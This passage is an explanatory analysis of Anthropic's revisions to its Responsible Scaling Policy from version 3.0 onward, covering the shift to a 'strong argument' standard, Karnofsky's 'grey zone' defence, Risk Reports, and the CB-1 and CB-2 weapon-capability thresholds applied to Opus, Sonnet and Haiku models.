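On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy it had applied to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer requires the company to act as though a model has crossed a threshold if it cannot show otherwise. Instead, the new policy sets out what any developer should be able to argue about a model with a given ability. If a model can help people with basic technical training, the developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

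Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to argue about what a model could do with its restrictions removed, and a model that failed that test needed ASL-3. Under version 3.0, the developer still has to show that a model is safe, but the argument can include the restrictions. For a model like Opus 4, Anthropic can argue that its classifiers and security are good enough, so whether the model has the ASL-3 capability, which Anthropic left open in May 2025, matters much less. A model like Sonnet 4 is harder to place because the new wording applies to systems "with the ability" to help significantly and gives no guidance on a model that only might have it.

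The requirement for a strong argument has also become a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow on its own. Anthropic does commit to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that can help beginners with known weapons, and it expects to keep meeting the recommendation for those models. The practical protection therefore remains in place at the level that concerned Opus 4, and the commitments are weaker mainly at the higher levels.

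Karnofsky defended the change by describing a "grey zone", in which a company cannot make a good case that the risk is low but also cannot convince most people that it is high. His example was the activation of ASL-3 in May 2025. In 2023, when he helped develop the idea of such policies, he had imagined a single line that companies would notice themselves crossing. He now thinks a company may be in the grey zone for a long time, and that if it stopped work on its own during that time, it would seem to be "crying wolf".

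This argument is much stronger against tying a very demanding response to a standard as easy to trigger as "could not rule out" than against tying a moderate one to it. Karnofsky counted the ASL-3 safeguards as a partial success because he believed Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, though he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. A critic could reply that a company that relaxes its standard when compliance becomes burdensome was never bound by it, and the treatment of Opus 4.5 gives some support to this view. Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can distort a company's judgement of its own models, and the treatment of Opus 4.5 might be an example of that too.

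Version 3.0 could make future decisions easier to check. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every model it offers to the public and states the risk that remains after safeguards. But the policy guarantees a full outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams. A doubtful decision about biology, such as the one on Sonnet 4, would not by itself trigger a review. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one.

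### From CBRN-3 to CB-1

Anthropic now calls the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons CB-1. Its Transparency Hub describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). CB-1 is narrower than CBRN-3 because it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and the policy adds that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Both thresholds concern the same kind of attacker, and neither defines "significantly". A separate threshold, CB-2, covers new kinds of weapon.

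Anthropic has since made the threshold for new weapons more precise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the test is whether a model could replace a specialist whose expertise might be shared by only hundreds of people in the world. The wording for known weapons has not changed since version 3.0. Anthropic still has not published a figure for how much help to a beginner is too much, and the lack of one made the 2.53× and 1.70× results hard to judge.

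The question now comes up less often because Anthropic also applies the protections to its smaller models. In the autumn of 2026 it released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with the same filters as Claude Opus 5, saying it would "treat" both as meeting CB-1. Anthropic used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5, as it had for Haiku 4.5 a year earlier, but this time it applied the stricter protection. On four tests related to the threshold, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, which already had those safeguards. Each Haiku model therefore received the same level of protection as the larger model it resembled, which for Haiku 4.5 was Sonnet 4.
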